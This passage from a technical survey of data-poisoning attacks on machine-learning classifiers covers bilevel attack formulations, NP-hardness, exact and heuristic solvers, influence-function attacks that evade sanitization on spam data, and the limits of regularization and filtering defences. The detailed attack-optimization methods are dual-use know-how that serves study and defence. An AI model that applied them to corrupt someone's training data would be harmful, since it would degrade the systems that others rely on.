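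The shift covers only parameters close to one trained network. In the two-feature example, suppose training on point A starts and ends at θ₂ = 3. A shift of length 0.05 would lower the outer loss from 6.48 to about 6.2, but another minimizer of the same training loss gives 1.98. The search would therefore greatly overestimate the worst case. Changing the architecture poses a similar problem, and SAPA's advantage shrank when He and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the fully perturbed data. Accuracy was 36.5% with SAPA and 40.6% without it.

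The main alternative is to optimize the poison against several networks with different initializations and architectures and average the results. This method covers models that are far apart, but its running time grows quickly with the number of networks. In targeted and backdoor attacks, He and colleagues found that SAPA was about as successful as averaging and took much less time. They left indiscriminate attacks out of this comparison because averaging was too slow when every training image had to change.

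### A learner who also tunes hyperparameters

Training usually involves hyperparameters, settings such as the regularization weight that the learner chooses separately from the model's parameters. Most poisoning attacks treat hyperparameters as constants, but a learner who tunes them after the data is poisoned can respond by changing them as well as the parameters.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, include this response in the attacker's problem. The learner has a small set of trusted validation data V and uses it to choose the hyperparameters Λ. The outer level then has two objectives,

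minimize L(V, θ\*) over Λ, and maximize A(T, θ\*) over P,

subject to θ\* ∈ arg min over θ of J(D ∪ P, Λ, θ),

where A is the attacker's objective on some target data T. In the worst case for an indiscriminate attack, the attacker knows V and maximizes the same validation loss that the learner minimizes, so the outer level becomes

min over Λ, max over P, of L(V, θ\*(P, Λ)).

The solver starts with copies of training points whose labels it has flipped. In each round, it trains the model for a fixed number of steps and estimates the hypergradients for P and Λ. It then updates the poison's features by gradient ascent and the hyperparameters by gradient descent.

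The regression example shows how much tuning can matter. Add a ridge penalty (λ/2)θ², fix u at 2, and let v range from −2 to 10. The trained slope is

θ = (5 + 2v)/(9 + λ).

If λ stays at zero, the attacker's best choice is v = 10, which raises the slope to 2.78 and the outer loss to 7.90. A learner who tunes λ on clean data can undo this attack, because λ = 16 brings the slope back to 1. Against this learner, the attacker does better with v = −2, which pulls the slope towards zero. The penalty also shrinks the slope, so the learner's best choice is λ = 0, and the loss is 1.98.

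The order of moves matters here too. A learner who must commit to λ before seeing the poison should choose λ = 4, which makes v = −2 and v = 10 equally damaging, with a loss of 2.13. Read literally, the min-max formula describes this learner. A learner who tunes on data that is already poisoned moves second and limits the loss to 1.98. Because the two values differ, the example has no saddle point, a pair (v, λ) from which neither player would want to move. A solver that takes gradient steps on both variables at once searches for such a pair, with no guarantee of finding one.

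In the 2020 experiments, the learner had 512 training points and 171 validation points, and the attacker controlled up to 85 points. One network with two hidden layers learned to tell dogs from fish. With very weak regularization, its test error reached 12% when the attacker poisoned 16.6% of the data. With tuned regularization, the error rose moderately and levelled off once the attacker had poisoned about 10% of the data.

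Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, repeated the analysis with 5,000 training points, replacing up to 35% of them with poison. They tested logistic regression and small neural networks on three two-class image problems, averaging over ten random splits. Without regularization, the attacks raised the test error substantially. They also did so for logistic regression when the learner chose the regularization weight by cross-validation on clean data and then kept it fixed. A very large fixed weight limited the damage but raised the error when there was no attack. Tuning the weight on trusted data gave low error without poison and, when logistic regression was heavily poisoned, errors similar to those with the large weight. The tuned weight rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Squared and absolute penalties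 gave similar protection.

From these results, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations with fixed weights were too pessimistic about robustness. But the benefit depends on the trusted data, because ordinary cross-validation on a poisoned training set would score each weight partly by how well the model fits the poison. More trusted data does not always help, because the attacker in these experiments also sees it and can use it to make poison that generalizes better. With tuned squared penalties, a smaller validation set gave lower test error on two of the three image problems and higher error on the third.

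### When regularization makes poisoning worse

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can make a learner easier to poison. They attacked a linear SVM trained on the Enron spam data, adding 3% poison designed to pass data sanitization. The attacker assumed a regularization weight of 0.09, while the defender's weight ranged from 0.009 to 0.9. When the defender removed points far from the centre of their class, test error generally rose as this weight increased. Their explanation is that a heavily regularized model has more difficulty fitting the clean and poisoned points together, so it fits the clean points less well.

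The effect depended on the attack and the defence. At the lowest weight, an attack based on influence functions produced less than 10% error, but one based on the min-max relaxation still produced 22%. Stronger regularization could also help a defender who removed points with high training loss, because it changed the model enough to expose some of the poisoned points.

The two findings are compatible. In the regression example, a penalty cancels the poison at v = 10 but adds to the damage at v = −2, where raising λ from 0 to 9 increases the outer loss from 1.98 to 2.23. A learner with trusted data would raise λ in the first case and leave it at zero in the second. For any given poison, choosing the penalty weight that minimizes validation loss cannot give a higher validation loss than fixing the weight in advance. Koh and colleagues did not tune the weight this way. They varied it while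 keeping the poison the same, so underfitting, which a large penalty causes even without an attack, could also explain part of the rise in error.

The attacks also differ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replace a large share of the training data with points that can take any valid feature values and face no filter, and they say these different assumptions rule out a direct comparison. The attacker in the spam experiment adds far fewer points but chooses them to survive filtering, and in two of the three attacks also chooses points that the poisoned model will fit well. Neither paper tests tuned regularization against this second kind of poison. On the Enron data, the error was 3% without poison and 22% with poison at the lowest weight, which suggests that tuning would not have been enough.

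## Why the problem is hard, and when it can be solved exactly

Finding the best poison is hard for three reasons. First, no known algorithm can find it in reasonable time in the worst case. Second, the outer problem is usually nonconvex even when training is convex, so a search that improves the attack step by step can stop at one much weaker than the best. Third, the attacker has to train a model on each candidate attack to measure how much damage it does. Most scalable solvers reduce the computation per candidate and search only for a local optimum.

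### Worst-case complexity

Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when both objectives and all constraints are linear, so a fast algorithm for them would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Jeroslow proved this in 1985, and Bard gave another proof in 1991. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard showed in 1992 that the linear problem is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all its numbers are small.

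Linear bilevel programs are hard to solve because the follower's problem can force the leader into yes-or-no choices. Suppose the leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower picks the largest y that satisfies y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. Then y is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A heavy penalty on y in the leader's objective therefore forces x to be 0 or 1. With many such pairs, a linear bilevel program can express any integer program with binary variables, and integer programming is NP-hard.

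Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that for bilevel programs with polynomial objectives, deciding whether the leader can reach a given value is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level above NP in the hierarchy of complexity classes. The extra level comes from checking a proposed solution. If the inner problem is nonconvex, one must show both that some θ gives the leader a good value and that no other θ gives the follower a better one.

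Bolte and colleagues also show that smooth objectives can produce an outer problem with jumps, and that requiring the inner problem to be convex removes few of these irregularities. The two-feature regression from the previous section has such a jump if point B is replaced with a poisoned point at x = 0 and z = s whose answer is −3s. For any nonzero s, however small, the best fit is θ₂ = −3 and the outer loss is 4.5. At s = 0 the point has no influence, so gradient descent started at θ₂ = 0 stays there and the outer loss is zero. A ridge penalty smooths out the jump, giving θ₂ = −3s²/(s² + λ). The penalty makes the training loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Bolte and colleagues describe this as the favourable case, because the minimizer is then unique and varies smoothly.

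### A poisoning problem as hard as maximum cut

A short reduction from maximum cut shows that poisoning is NP-hard. The hardness of general bilevel programs does not establish this, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy to solve. Maximum cut is the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them.

Take a linear regression with one parameter θᵢ for each node i. For each node, the clean training set has one point, with feature i equal to 1, all other features equal to 0, and the answer 0. The attacker adds a second point with the same features and chooses only its answer vᵢ, between −1 and 1. Training sets θᵢ to the average of the two answers, vᵢ/2. For each link between nodes i and j, the validation set has one point with feature i equal to 1, feature j equal to −1 and the correct answer 0. The loss on that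 point is

½(θᵢ − θⱼ)² = (vᵢ − vⱼ)²/8.

The total loss is convex in each vᵢ, so some best attack uses only the extreme values −1 and 1. Each link then adds ½ to the loss if its two nodes have opposite signs, and nothing otherwise. The best attack is therefore a maximum cut of the graph. With 99 clean copies of each training point, the budget falls to about 1% and every θᵢ shrinks to vᵢ/100, but the best attack stays the same.

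So poisoning can be NP-hard even when training has a closed-form solution. Defenders cannot rely on this for protection, because NP-hardness only concerns the worst instances, and the validation set here was built to be difficult. Other instances are easy. The lake regression had a closed-form optimal attack, and an attacker who controls a single answer in a linear regression only needs to try its two extreme values. Attackers can also settle for less than the optimum. For maximum cut, a fast algorithm by Goemans and Williamson finds cuts whose expected size is at least 87% of the best.

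The general theorems are even less informative about neural networks, because they assume that the follower finds a global minimum, which network training does not guarantee. The attacker only needs to know what the learner's actual algorithm returns, and can find out by running it.

### Local maxima in the regression example

The running example shows how the outer problem can be nonconvex although training is convex. Fix the answer of the poisoned point at v = −2 and let the attacker choose u between −6 and 6. For every u, the training loss is a parabola in θ with second derivative 5 + u², so it has exactly one minimum, θ = (5 − 2u)/(5 + u²). Substituting this into the outer loss gives

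2.5 · u²(u + 2)²/(5 + u²)².

This function is zero at u = −2 and at u = 0, the two positions where the poisoned point has no effect. Gradient ascent with small steps cannot cross either valley, so its result depends on where it starts.

| Starting point | Ascent ends at | Trained slope | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 ≤ u < −2 | u = −6 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| −2 < u < 0 | u ≈ −0.85 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
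| 0 < u ≤ 6 | u ≈ 5.85 | −0.17 | 3.43 |

When u is between −2 and 0, the poisoned point lies below the left-hand side of the clean line and makes the fitted line slightly steeper. Everywhere else, the point makes the line flatter. An attacker who starts at u = −1 ends up doing only about a fiftieth of the maximum possible damage. The hypergradient there is zero, so the search gives no sign that a better attack exists elsewhere.

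Restarting from random points usually solves this small problem. Starting points in half of the range lead to the best attack, so five random starts miss it only about 3% of the time. Restarts work less well with more variables. If ten coordinates each had a landscape like this one and did not interact, a random start would be on the right side in all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. Real coordinates do interact, so this example only illustrates how quickly the odds can worsen.

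### From two levels to one

Exact methods begin by replacing training with its optimality conditions, as Mei and Zhu did, but then use a solver that searches the whole feasible set. In the example, the attacker maximizes 2.5(θ − 1)² over u and θ together, subject to

θ(5 + u²) = 5 − 2u and −6 ≤ u ≤ 6.

For a neural network this replacement would not be exact, since the gradient is also zero at saddle points and poor local minima.

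The rewritten problem is still nonconvex because the constraint contains products of unknowns. Global solvers use branch and bound. They divide the feasible set into pieces, compute an upper bound on the outer loss in each piece, and discard any piece whose bound is below the loss achieved by the best attack found so far.

Suppose ascent from u = 2 has found the attack with a loss of 3.43. The solver can bound the loss on an interval by combining the largest value of |u(u + 2)| there with the smallest value of 5 + u². This gives upper bounds of 2.26 for the interval from −6 to −4.5, 1.61 from −4.5 to −3, and 0.90 from −3 to 0. All three are below 3.43, so no negative u gives a better attack. The solver then subdivides the positive side until the highest remaining bound is close enough to 3.43. The difference between this bound and the loss of the best attack found is the optimality gap, and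 a gap of zero proves that the attack is optimal.

Solvers usually get their bounds by replacing each product of two variables with linear inequalities that hold when both variables stay within known limits. Tighter limits on the variables give tighter bounds, so much of the work on exact poisoning goes into establishing limits on how far the poison can move the model's parameters. Solvers also divide the search space into pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially because each additional poisoned feature adds a dimension to divide.

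SVM training adds another complication because its usual form has inequality constraints, so its KKT conditions include complementarity constraints. For each training point, either a multiplier or the slack in the corresponding inequality must be zero. A mixed-integer solver uses a binary variable to choose which one is zero and a large constant M to limit the other. With n training points, there can be 2ⁿ or more combinations of these choices. If M is too small, it may exclude the true solution, and if it is too large, the solver's bounds on the optimal value become weak.

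### Linear and ridge regression

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) rewrites an attack on linear regression as a single-level problem and solves it with a commercial solver. It optimizes the poisoned points either all at once or in batches, fixing each batch before optimizing the next. The resulting attacks did more damage than an earlier benchmark on two realistic datasets. The reformulation is exact, but the solver found only local optima, so the attacks may not be the strongest possible.

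*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) extends this attack to categorical features, such as a house's neighbourhood. The usual encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A poisoned row has to follow the same pattern, which makes the attacker's problem mixed-integer. The global solver Gurobi could find the optimum only with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type. With three poisoned points it was slow to improve on its first solutions, and at the sizes used in earlier work it never got past the first linear relaxation.

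Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore use a heuristic for realistic sizes. It first optimizes the numerical features in batches, keeping the other poisoned points in the training set. Then, for each poisoned point, it tries the categories with the highest and lowest regression coefficients, and keeps a change only if it increases the damage. Finally, it optimizes the numerical features again.

They compared the heuristic with their own runs of the 2021 batch method, using 300 training points and ten random splits of the data. On house-price data with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, the heuristic produced a mean squared error on the clean training data 5–9% higher than the batch method did, depending on the budget (4% to 20%). It took 18–23 minutes, compared with 13–15 for the batch method. On healthcare data with 3 numerical and 38 categorical features, the error was 1–4% higher.

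Part of the improvement came from the numerical features alone. In a separate test with the categories held fixed, the new batch procedure increased the error by up to 7.8% over the old one. Both procedures could choose from the same attacks, so the old one's attacks cannot all have been optimal. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how close their own attacks are to optimal.

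### Logistic regression

The reformulation by Costa and colleagues is the most developed attempt to measure this distance. The training condition has two sources of nonconvexity, the logistic function (sigmoid) and the products of unknowns. The reformulation removes the sigmoid completely and confines the products to a small set.

Let t be the model's score for a point, with its sign arranged so that the loss is log(1 + eᵗ). The derivative of this loss is the sigmoid of t. Instead of computing the sigmoid, the reformulation introduces a free variable α between 0 and 1 for every training point and uses the inequality

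log(1 + eᵗ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αt ≥ 0.

The left side is zero only when α equals the sigmoid of t. At t = 0, for example, α = 0.5 gives zero and α = 0.9 gives 0.37. If the sum of these expressions over all points is at most zero, each must be zero, so every α equals the sigmoid of its t.

The product αt would make this condition nonconvex, but the training condition eliminates it. With coefficients β and a penalty λ‖β‖², the training condition implies that the products αt sum to −2λ‖β‖². Substituting this sum leaves a single convex inequality. The same identities make the attacker's objective concave, so it is easy to maximize. Replacing each poisoned feature vector x with h = αx then makes the training condition linear. The only remaining nonconvex constraints are αt = ±β·h, which contain products involving the poisoned points.

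Costa and colleagues tested both formulations on eight datasets with four budgets, from 5% to 20% of the training set, giving SCIP one hour per run. The table shows results for four of the datasets at the 5% budget.

| Dataset | Training points | Clean loss under best attack found | Gap, direct formulation | Gap, reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (cancer diagnosis) | 205 | 45.6 | 227% | 62% |
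| Banknote (counterfeits) | 412 | 210.0 | 43% | 18% |
| Spambase (spam) | 1,380 | 913.0 | 10% | 6% |
| Smarket (stock index) | 375 | 262.0 | 4% | 4% |

On Spambase, for instance, no attack can raise the clean loss more than 6% above 913. Across all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, the reformulation reduced the gap by a median factor of 1.6 and a maximum factor of 4.35. None of the 128 runs, including those with tighter limits on the variables, proved an attack optimal.

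The gaps for the direct formulation come from an upper bound given by a formula that Costa and colleagues also derive, which SCIP did not improve in an hour of computation. A model with every coefficient set to zero predicts 50% for every point, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, per point. The trained model cannot have a higher total training loss than this model, so with n clean and q poisoned points its clean loss is at most (n + q) log 2. For Biopsy this bound is 149, compared with 45.6 for the best attack found.

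A small gap also does not mean the solver has done well. On Smarket, the clean model was right only 51% of the time, so its loss was already close to that of random guessing and no attack could raise it much. The reformulation helped less as the budget grew, probably because every extra poisoned point adds products to the nonconvex constraints. Costa and colleagues found that tighter limits on the variables barely affected the terms for the poisoned points, the source of the remaining difficulty.

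Finding damaging attacks took far less time. A local solver with five random starts needed less than a second on average for seven of the datasets, and between 8 and 68 seconds on Spambase. With a 5% budget, its attacks reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on Spambase and 13 on Banknote, but by only 1.4 on Biopsy. On Spambase they reached an average clean loss of about 908 over five splits, close to the 913 that SCIP found on one of those splits. Local search may therefore be near the optimum, though the upper bound of 967 does not rule out a better attack.

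### Poisoning a linear classifier without a bilevel solver

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that a linear classifier can be poisoned without solving a bilevel problem. Their method, Beta Poisoning, adds points labelled as one class where the other class is densest. To attack a classifier that distinguishes 4s from 0s, for example, it would add typical-looking 4s labelled as 0. No straight boundary can then separate the two classes.

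The method estimates the density of the target class by placing a smooth bump on each validation example of that class and averaging the bumps. It builds each poisoned image as a weighted sum of a few real examples and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on the density. About 15 weights were enough for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and 30 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. The attacker never trains the target model and does not need its training set.

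Cinà and colleagues compared Beta Poisoning with gradient-based bilevel attacks, including the 2012 SVM attack. They used 400 training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10, and added poison until it made up 20% of the training set. The times below are for producing all of the poison against a strongly regularized classifier.

| Classifier and task | Bilevel attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
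| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

Beta Poisoning lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when regularization was weak. This is good evidence that the heuristic is useful, but not that it matches the bilevel optimum. The competing algorithms follow gradients and can stop at local maxima, although Cinà and colleagues describe them as solving the bilevel problem exactly. When a heuristic does more damage than a gradient-based attack under the same constraints, the gradient search probably missed the optimum. The running times also depend partly on the solvers. The local solver that Costa and colleagues used produced 69 poisoned emails for Spambase in about a minute, although that problem, with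 57 features per email, was much smaller than the CIFAR-10 one.

Cinà and colleagues themselves show a two-dimensional example in which the bilevel objective favours a corner of the feasible set far from the dense region that Beta Poisoning picks. In the regression example, the closest equivalent of Beta Poisoning puts the point in the middle of the clean inputs, at u = 1.5, with the wrong answer v = −2. The outer loss is then 1.31, against 3.43 for the best u between −6 and 6. If the attacker has to stay within the range of the clean inputs, from 1 to 2, the highest possible loss is 1.98. The heuristic therefore falls furthest short of the best attack when the feasible set extends far beyond the clean data.

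Staying inside the dense region gives the poison a recognizable pattern. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that the poisoned points form a tight cluster near the mean of the class they imitate. One of their defences flags points unusually close to their nearest neighbours, and another flags points close to the mean of the opposite class. With 20% poison, each defence caught every poisoned point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging a clean one.

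These perfect scores are optimistic because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the distance thresholds that worked best on data where they knew which points were poisoned. The second defence also needs to know which class the attacker is imitating. An attacker who expected either filter could spread out the poisoned points, and Gulciftci and Gursoy leave such attacks to future work.

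## Gradients from the optimality conditions: KKT systems and influence functions

Global solvers can handle only small attacks, so most attackers improve the poison step by step, using the hypergradient at each step. Implicit differentiation computes the hypergradient from a single training run, because the optimality conditions that hold at the end of training also determine how the trained parameters respond to a change in the poison.

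### Differentiating the training condition

Let x be the features of one poisoned point. At the trained parameters θ\*, the gradient of the training loss J with respect to θ is zero:

∇J(x, θ\*) = 0.

If x changes slightly, the gradient at the old θ\* is no longer zero, and θ\* has to move until it is. The direct effect of changing x and the effect of the resulting change in θ\* must therefore cancel:

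M + H · dθ\*/dx = 0.

H is the Hessian, and M is the mixed derivative, the rate at which the training gradient changes with x while θ stays fixed. Solving this equation gives dθ\*/dx = −H⁻¹M. If b is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to θ, the chain rule then gives the implicit hypergradient

dL/dx = −bᵀH⁻¹M.

In the regression example, the training gradient with a poisoned point (u, v) is 5(θ − 1) + u(uθ − v). At u = 1 and v = −2, it is zero when θ = 0.5. The Hessian is 5 + u² = 6, and the mixed derivative with respect to u is 2uθ − v = 3, so dθ/du = −3/6 = −0.5. The derivative of the outer loss with respect to θ is 5(θ − 1) = −2.5, so the hypergradient is (−2.5)(−0.5) = 1.25. Retraining with u = 1.01 instead of 1 raises the outer loss from 0.625 to about 0.6375, which is also a rate of about 1.25.

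### The support vector machine

An SVM needs different conditions because the hinge loss has a kink at the edge of the margin. Biggio and colleagues differentiate the KKT conditions, in which every training point has a weight α between 0 and a fixed limit C. Correctly classified points outside the margin have α = 0 and no effect on the classifier. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have α = C. Only the margin support vectors, which lie on the edge of the margin, have weights in between.

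When the poisoned point moves slightly, the weights at 0 and C do not change. The weights of the margin support vectors and the classifier's intercept adjust so that these points remain exactly on the margin. Differentiating that requirement gives a linear system with one equation per margin support vector and one for the intercept, which can be much smaller than a system covering every training point.

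The derivative holds only while the set of margin support vectors stays the same. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with a clean negative example at 1 and a clean positive one at 3, and the SVM's boundary is midway between the nearest opposite examples. A poisoned positive example at 2.8 puts the boundary at 1.9, where it moves half as fast as the poisoned point. Extrapolating from this derivative, moving the point to 3.6 would shift the boundary to 2.3. But the boundary stops at 2 once the point passes 3, because the clean example there becomes the nearest positive one.

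Biggio and colleagues therefore take small steps of fixed length and update the SVM after each one. They also warn that a poisoned point can move to a position where its weight is zero. The hypergradient is then zero too, and the attack stops. This can happen if the point starts too close to the boundary of the class it is labeled as.

### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, to measure how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to larger machine learning models. They ask how the trained parameters change when a point z receives slightly more weight in training. The mixed derivative for this change is simply the gradient of the loss on z, so the parameters change at the rate

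−H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ\*),

where ℓ is the loss on one point. Multiplying this rate by 1 estimates the effect of adding the point, and multiplying it by −1 estimates the effect of removing it.

These estimates are linear extrapolations from the current model, so they are most accurate when the change is small relative to the data. For example, the clean regression model has a slope of 1 and a Hessian of 5. If we add the point (2, −2), the gradient of the loss on that point is 8, so the estimated new slope is 1 − 8/5 = −0.6, but retraining gives 0.11. With 100 copies of each clean point, the Hessian is 500, the estimate is 0.9840 and retraining gives 0.9841.

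Editing a training point moves weight from the original to the edited version, so the estimated change in the parameters is −H⁻¹ times the difference between their gradients. For a small edit to the features, this difference is M times the edit, which recovers the implicit hypergradient. Koh and Liang therefore describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to the gradient attacks of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu. The formula with two gradients also covers changes that cannot be small, such as replacing a word or flipping a label, although Koh and Liang did not test such attacks.

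The formulas above sum the training losses. Many papers average them instead, which divides each point's influence by the number of points. Koh and colleagues leave out this factor in their attacks on data sanitization. The omission changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and they tune the step size anyway.

### Replacing the inverse with one linear solve

The attacker never needs the matrix H⁻¹ itself. It is enough to find the vector s that satisfies

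Hs = b,

because the hypergradient for any poisoned point is then −sᵀM. The vector s does not depend on which poisoned point is about to move, so one solve serves all of them. In the regression example, 6s = −2.5 gives s = −0.417. Multiplying −s by the mixed derivative for u, which is 3, gives 1.25, and multiplying it by the mixed derivative for v, which is −1, gives −0.417. The attacker should therefore raise u and lower v.

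Solvers for this system use Hessian-vector products. The product of H with a vector is the rate at which the gradient changes as θ moves in that vector's direction. Automatic differentiation computes this product in about the time it takes to compute one gradient, without storing H.

The conjugate gradient method solves the system Hs = b by minimizing ½sᵀHs − bᵀs, which has the same solution when H is positive definite (the training loss curves upward in every direction). Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. An exact solution can take as many iterations as the model has parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

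Koh and Liang also use a stochastic method based on the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

The iteration starts with s = b and repeatedly replaces s with b + (I − H)s. In the regression example, this diverges because H = 6. The attacker therefore first multiplies the training loss by 0.1, which reduces the Hessian to 0.6 and leaves the trained slope unchanged. After correcting for the scaling, the first four estimates of the hypergradient are 0.75, 1.05, 1.17 and 1.22, approaching 1.25.

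In a larger model, the series converges slowly in flat directions. If the scaled loss has curvature 0.01 in some direction, 100 terms recover only 63% of s in that direction. Neural networks often have both very steep and very flat directions, which Liao and colleagues give as a reason why short series are inaccurate for them. Their alternative, KFAC, approximates the curvature layer by layer with matrices small enough to invert directly.

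The stochastic method saves time by estimating H from one randomly chosen training point at each step. For a logistic regression on 55,000 digit images with 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps, a total of 50,000 single-point products, which is fewer than one pass over the data requires. Ignoring constant factors, forming and inverting the Hessian would take about 4 × 10¹² operations, while the stochastic method takes about 8 × 10⁸ to compute the influence of every training point on one test point. The estimates closely matched the effect of removing points and retraining.

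### The influence attack

Koh and colleagues turn these pieces into an attack on a linear SVM:

1. Copy random clean points, flip their labels, and use as the initial poison only copies that would pass the sanitization rule.
2. Train the model on the clean and poisoned points that pass the rule.
3. Compute the gradient b of the loss on the attacker's evaluation data, and solve Hs = b.
4. Move each poisoned point a short distance along its hypergradient −sᵀM.
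5. Replace any point that has left the feasible set with the nearest point inside it.
6. Refit the sanitization rule to the new data and return to step 2.

Text features are word counts, so the attack treats them as continuous during the search and then randomly rounds them to whole numbers.

In the regression example, two updates reach the maximum outer loss if u must stay between 1 and 2, v is fixed at −2 and the step size is 0.4. At u = 1, the hypergradient is 1.25, so the first update moves u to 1.5. Retraining then gives a slope of 0.28 and an outer loss of 1.31. The new hypergradient is 1.41, which would move u to 2.06, so the projection in step 5 returns it to 2, where the outer loss is 1.98.

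The hinge loss needs special treatment in step 3. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the Hessian contains no information about how close a point is to the kink. Koh and Liang found that influence estimates for an SVM then greatly exaggerated the effect of removing a point. They replaced the hinge with the smooth function

t log(1 + exp((1 − m)/t)),

where m is the point's margin and t is a small number. As t shrinks, this function approaches the hinge. With t = 0.001, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original hinge loss.

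Koh and colleagues simplify the attack by proving that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, copies of two distinct poisoned points, one from each class, can produce any model that a more varied attack with the same budget could. The proof allows fractional copies and assumes a fixed feasible set that is convex for each class. With only two points to optimize, the attack computes two hypergradients and two projections per iteration, but it was still too slow for a set of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 features. On the smaller Enron spam data, 3% poison raised the error to more than 20% despite sanitization.

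Koh and Liang used the same gradient for a targeted attack on a network that distinguished dogs from fish. They changed training images so slightly that the stored 8-bit pixel values stayed the same. They ran a separate attack for each of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 57% of these test images, and changing ten flipped all but one. In another experiment, changing one training image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog.

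This experiment provides little evidence about retraining a deep network, because only the last layer was retrained. That amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, so the learner's problem was convex. The attack also had an unusually sensitive target. The pixel changes were tiny, but they changed the images' final-layer features a lot, in directions where the training data varied little. The Hessian is small in those directions, which makes the hypergradient large. Koh and Liang expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

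### What fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum, that the minimum is unique, and that the Hessian there is invertible. Logistic regression with a squared penalty satisfies all three if the learner trains it to convergence, but deep networks generally violate them.

If the Hessian has zero or negative curvature in some directions, solvers add a damping term λ to its diagonal, which makes the system solvable but changes the solution. In a direction with zero curvature, the estimated response is the mixed derivative divided by λ, so reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the response ten times larger.

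When training stops early, continuing it changes the model even if the data stay the same. In the regression example without poison, three steps of gradient descent from zero left the slope at 0.875, and further training would raise it to 1. An attacker who compared this unfinished model with a fully retrained, poisoned one would attribute the effect of the extra training to the poison.

The implicit hypergradient also describes only how the minimum near the current parameters moves, and retraining from a new random start may reach a different minimum.

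### How accurate are the estimates?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They began with a tiny network on the Iris flower data, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a squared penalty on the parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also gave worse estimates. Since these tests used the exact Hessian, better linear solvers would not have removed the error.

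For larger networks, Basu and colleagues selected the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a chosen test image. They removed one image at a time, each time briefly retraining the network from its existing parameters. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, test image with highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with median loss |
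|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Influence estimates mostly become less accurate with network depth, but their accuracy also depends heavily on the test image. Weight decay did not always help. On the CIFAR-10 image with the highest loss, VGG13 had a correlation of 0.79 without it and 0.67 with it. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. The comparison was unreliable there, because two more passes over the unchanged data shifted the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily be more than the effect of removing a single training image.

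*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates this disagreement into five parts. Three come from the starting point for retraining, damping and unfinished training, and the other two come from errors in the linear approximation and the linear solver. The first three accounted for most of the disagreement across image, regression and language tasks.

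Bae and colleagues therefore proposed comparing influence estimates with a different standard, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and reduces the weight on one training point, while penalizing changes to the network's parameters and to its predictions on the training set. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with this standard and with two kinds of retraining on a tenth of MNIST.

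| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

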